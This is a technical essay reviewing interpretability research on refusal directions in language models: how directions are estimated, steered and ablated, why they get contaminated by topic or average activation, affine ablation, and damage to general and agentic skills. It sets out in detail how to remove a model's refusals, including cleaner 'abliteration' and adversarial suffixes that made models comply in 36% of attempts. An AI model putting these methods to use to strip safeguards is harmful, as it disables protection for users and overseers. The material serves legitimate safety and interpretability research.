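Even the median may overstate how much two kinds of refusal share. Joad and colleagues subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts for almost every kind, which by itself makes the directions look alike. Suppose the averages for kind A, kind B and the harmless prompts are three vectors a, b and c, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then (a − c)·(b − c) = c·c = 1, both differences have length √2, and their cosine is 1/2, although A and B have nothing in common. Needless refusals of safe requests had their own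 harmless prompts. Their direction had cosines of 0.39 to 0.72 with the other safety kinds but only −0.06 to 0.24 with the four kinds that don't concern safety. So the safety refusals seem to share a direction, and the others may share much less with them than the median suggests.

Nearly all the directions could still make a model refuse. Joad and colleagues steered along each one on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. At the strengths they report, every direction except the one for incomplete requests made all three models refuse at least 85% of the prompts in each half. They conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether a model refuses and differ mainly in *how* they make it refuse. In Gemma, for example, steering along the direction for missing abilities produced replies about being a text-based AI. But differences in refusal rates are hard to detect when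 a model refuses nearly everything. In a weaker version of the test in Gemma, one safety direction produced 7 more correct refusals per 100 than another but also 22 more needless ones, so the trade-off isn't quite the same for every direction.

Removing the directions produced much larger differences. In Gemma, 10 of the 11 directions each turned at most 4% of refusals into answers when removed. Adding a vector can trigger refusal in many ways, but removing one prevents refusal only if the model was using it to refuse.

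There is some evidence that different kinds of refusal share a common core. Joad and colleagues broke Gemma's activations into 16,384 features, using a network trained so that only a few are active at once. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused from answered prompts. At a middle layer, any two of these lists shared between 767 and 977 features. That overlap is large, but ten features were enough for steering, so many of the shared ones may hardly matter.

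The other main evidence is a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds, which removed 70–87% of refusals according to the paper's main table. But according to its appendix, the 87% figure for Qwen came from a direction estimated from curated prompts in one safety dataset, and the mixed directions removed 35% on average. Another direction from the same dataset removed only 12.5%, so the choice of prompts can evidently matter as much as the kind of refusal.

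Refusals unrelated to safety are often useful in an agent. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, the model refused at most 15% of the safety prompts it had refused before, and 34–45% of the other prompts it had refused. They take the remaining refusals as a sign that other directions are involved. But the model also lost over half of its refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Some may have become sensible clarifying questions, which a refusal classifier might not count. If the model guessed instead, an agent would no longer reliably stop when it doesn't have a file name.

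Refusals of harmful requests look much more uniform across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the same prompts into 13 languages and found that removing a direction derived from English also suppressed refusal in the others. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai transferred just as well, and the vectors were roughly parallel. r therefore probably doesn't mainly represent particular English words. It could still represent the prompts' topics, since translation keeps those.

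### Directions that control refusal without carrying it

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging over prompts. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions control refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors with no negative weights, such as 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ for basis vectors b₁ and b₂. Control became less reliable as they added dimensions, and larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

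In Gemma 2 2B, removing several nearly independent directions together suppressed more refusals than removing one. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of several separate mechanisms. The evidence is reasonable, but they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the ordinary refusal direction.

A direction can also control a behaviour that the model doesn't normally use it to produce. Suppose an activation has two relevant entries. The first is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 on every prompt, and a later block would stop refusals if it fell below −0.3. Removing the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) changes (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) on a harmful prompt, so refusal stops. On a harmless prompt, (0, 0) doesn't change. The edit looks precise, even though neither entry contributed to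 the original refusal.

Researchers call this an interpretability illusion. A difference of means risks including too much, but it can't produce this example at the layer where the difference is measured, because the second entry has the same average in both sets. An optimised direction can produce it, because the search selects for whatever changes the output and so risks finding something that the model never uses.

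Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by training suffixes for harmful prompts to reduce the presence of one of their independent directions and make the model comply. The suffixes greatly reduced it, and 36% of attempts succeeded. Text can therefore affect that direction, although the success may have come partly from other changes the suffixes caused.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

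The direction r could represent harm, with refusal only as a consequence. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the instruction, the model's activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing tokens, they resembled those for other accepted requests. The model seems to encode harmfulness first and refusal a few tokens later.

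Zhao and colleagues then took a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, they described a request and asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether it could cause harm.

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
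| Harmless | No | Certainly (when added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No |

The first row is the most informative because a vector that only made the model decline would not produce "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction apparently changes the model's judgement of harm. The refusal direction's "No" is harder to interpret, since it could be an honest answer or a refusal. A reply on the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* acknowledges that a steered model may ignore the question and decline.

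Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, but Gupta and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal largely share a direction. They compared the usual harmful-minus-harmless direction with one computed from refused and answered *harmful* prompts, and found cosines of 0.69 to 0.86. These results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues measured both directions at a single token, where the model is about to reply, so their harmful-minus-harmless direction would already include the decision to refuse. Refused prompts may also be more harmful on average than answered ones, which would raise the cosine further.

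Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned around the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and nearly at right angles in late layers, with a similar structure in five model families. An edit normally removes one fixed vector throughout the network. If that vector comes from a layer where the two directions are closely aligned, removing it also removes some of the model's ability to judge harm, which an agent could need to notice that a command will delete a customer's data.

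Joad and colleagues' results suggest that harmfulness can make up a large part of r. They subtracted answered harmless prompts from refused *harmless* ones, which should isolate refusal better because neither set is harmful. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual one. It was also noisier, with repeated estimates agreeing at 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the usual direction. But if the true directions were identical, that noise would lower their cosine only to about √(0.77 × 0.92) ≈ 0.84. The low cosine makes it hard to treat r as a general direction for refusing, though it doesn't prove that r is mostly harmfulness, because needless refusals may come from a somewhat different process.

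### What else differs between the prompts?

Harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than harm. Many harmful prompts are about hacking and weapons, while harmless ones ask for recipes and summaries. The two sets may also differ in length, tone and punctuation.

Suppose the first entry of an activation represents refusal and the second represents the topic of computer security. If the average activation on harmful prompts exceeds the average on harmless prompts by (3, 4), then the unit-length refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8).

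- A harmful request at (3, 4) becomes (0, 0), so refusal disappears completely.
- A harmless question about securing a server, at (0, 4), has 3.2 along r and becomes (−1.92, 1.44).

The edit passes any test of whether refusal is gone, but it also removes 64% of the topic signal from the harmless question. An agent that maintains servers would represent the subject it works on more weakly because of the prompts used to estimate r. Refusal and computer security have separate entries in this model, so a better estimate of r would avoid the loss.

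Surface features affect these estimates. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) took a harm direction at the last token of the instruction and measured how much of the variation along it depended on which token that was, such as a full stop or a question mark. The ending token accounted for the projections in 71 of 75 training runs. The projections also reflected something other than the ending token. Among prompts with the same ending, they still had an average corrected correlation of 0.74 between models trained on the same data recipe, for 21 of the recipes.

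This is more of a problem for harmfulness directions like Zhao and colleagues' than for ordinary refusal directions, which come from template tokens that are the same in every prompt. The activations at those tokens can still contain information about the topic, because attention copies it from earlier tokens. The blog post *harmfulness directions in olmo* also warns that a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts very well on familiar data by relying on wording or structure.

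Wang and colleagues (2024) found another kind of contamination when they studied false refusal, where a model rejects a safe question such as how to kill a Python process. To remove only these refusals and keep the justified ones, they computed a direction from safe prompts that the model wrongly refused. In Llama 2 7B, removing this direction also had a large effect on justified refusals. They then subtracted the direction's component along the ordinary refusal direction.

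| Requests answered by Llama 2 7B | Harmful | Safe but alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| False-refusal direction removed | 46.1% | 100% |
| The same, after separating it from ordinary refusal | 3.1% | 65.6% |

The separation removed almost all of the unwanted effect, and general test scores changed by about a point or less across five models. But it also made the direction less effective against false refusals, and over a third of the safe questions still went unanswered. This means part of the original direction's effect on false refusals came from a component shared with justified refusals. Cleaning a direction can't completely separate two behaviours if the model uses the same signal for both.

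### Zero is not a neutral value

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, developed a version of ablation that sets the component along r to its usual value on harmless prompts instead of to zero. An affine function is a linear one plus a constant, and the constant here is the component's average on harmless prompts:

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ_harmless)

In the earlier example, harmless prompts average 20 along r. Ordinary ablation moves a harmless prompt from 22 to 0, while the affine version moves it only to 20. Both methods erase the differences between prompts along r by giving every prompt the same value, but only the affine version keeps typical harmless activations near the values later layers normally receive.

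Marshall and colleagues tested steering based on this formula on ten models. The affine version differed most clearly from ordinary ablation in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ordinary ablation made the model produce strings of symbols and fragments, while the affine version gave coherent text. The researchers attribute the failure to the size of the shift, which was much larger than in Llama 2. The harmless average isn't a perfect reference point either, because the most reliable control came from values slightly beyond the two averages.

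An attention-only edit has the same problem on a smaller scale. If attention writes 12 along r on harmless prompts and 15 on harmful ones, the edit deletes the full 12 on harmless prompts, although only the extra 3 distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Orthogonalising a matrix can't avoid this, because it deletes everything the matrix writes along r, including the part that is the same on every prompt.

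### What Gupta and colleagues' controls found

Gupta and colleagues ran several checks that would reveal a contaminated direction. They measured next-token KL divergence on 48 ordinary requests; Arditi and colleagues had set a limit of 0.1 for this divergence. They also removed r and three other directions separately and compared the effects on refusals in chat. The other directions were r after subtracting its overlap with the model's average activation, a random direction, and the average activation itself. A dash marks output that was too often repetitive or meaningless to score.

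| | KL with r removed | Refusals, original | r removed | r without the average | Random | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.59 | 78% | 94% | 95% | 78% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 49% | 33% | 35% | 47% | 50% |
| Command R 7B | 0.04 | 68% | 33% | 48% | 69% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.34 | 66% | – | 100% | 68% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 69% | 62% | 64% | 69% | 34% |

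A KL of 0.1 means that the edited model gives the original's next tokens about 10% less probability, as a geometric average. At 11.34, it gives them about 84,000 times less, and Gemma unsurprisingly stopped producing sensible text. Subtracting the direction's overlap with the average activation restored coherence, which fits the affine account well, but the repaired direction made Gemma refuse every harmful request.

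Qwen's result is harder to explain, because refusals rose to 95% even with the average subtracted. If removing r raised refusals only because zero was an unnatural value, subtracting the average should have helped. Harmful prompts should lie at or above zero along the corrected direction, so removing it should reduce refusal. The increase may have occurred because the average at one layer doesn't match the averages at the others, where the researchers also removed the direction, or because this direction doesn't do what its name suggests in Qwen.

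In Llama, removing the average activation, which has no special connection with harm, halved refusals, while removing r lowered them by only 7 points. A fall in refusals therefore isn't enough to show that someone has found the refusal direction.

Removing the random directions changed refusals by at most 2 points, but this is a weak control because activations typically have only a small component along a random direction. In a model with 5,000 dimensions and activations of length 100, that component is typically about 100/√5000 ≈ 1.4. If the component along r is 30, removing r disturbs the activations far more, and some of the effect could come from the size of the change alone. A better control would remove an unrelated direction along which the activations have as large a component as they do along r.

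The choice of layer probably explains many of these failures. Picking the layer where the two averages are furthest apart favours late layers, because activations tend to grow with depth. Only Command R's direction passed the KL check. Qwen and Llama had other layers that would have passed, but Mistral and Gemma had none in the range searched. These results are better evidence of the risk of using an unscreened direction than of how the best available estimate would perform.

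### How much damage comes from a poor estimate?

The damage from removing refusal varies greatly with the choice of direction, which suggests that refusal and general ability are at least partly separable. Marshall and colleagues got coherent text from a model that ordinary ablation had broken. A cleaning method from January 2026 reduced the KL divergence in one model from 2.088 to 0.044 while removing the same amount of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised directions avoided about 40% of the fall on TruthfulQA. They also found that most ordinary candidate directions in many Qwen 2.5 models had excessive side effects.

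So if a skill gets worse after abliteration, that is poor evidence that it shares a pathway with refusal. When an edited agent can no longer call tools, the first explanation to check is that the removed direction captured more than refusal.

However, cleaning removes only the contaminants that someone has thought to look for. It also hasn't been shown to eliminate the damage, since most of the TruthfulQA loss remained after both the optimisation and the more careful edit of Qwen3.5-27B.

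Low KL on ordinary prompts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because small changes add up over a long reply and because KL depends on the prompts chosen. Command R's direction passed with a KL of 0.04 on general requests, but it reached 0.14 on the harmless prompts from Gupta and colleagues' own benchmark and would have failed. Mistral's rose from 0.25 to 0.91. An agent's prompts differ even more from those used for screening.

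Averaging can hide rare failures too. If some behaviour matters on one prompt in 100, a set of 48 prompts has a 62% chance of containing no example of it. If the set does contain one, and the KL on that prompt is 4, it adds only 4/48 ≈ 0.08 to the average, so the edit could still pass. When people choose or train a direction to have low KL on a certain type of prompt, a low score on that type isn't independent evidence that the edit is harmless.

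Contamination could matter more for an attention-only edit than for a full one. If attention mostly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and late MLPs turn that distinction into a refusal, the part of r that attention writes may contain more information about topic and harmfulness than about refusal. Editing attention alone would then remove much of that information, but the MLPs could still produce refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this. A test could compare two edits to the attention output projections of the same model, one removing a direction estimated in the usual way and the other removing a direction cleaned of topic and average activation. If both edits reduced refusal equally but only the first made the agent worse at long, harmless tasks, the damage would come from contamination in the usual estimate. If both did the same damage, it would become much more likely that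 refusal and agentic skill really share a direction.
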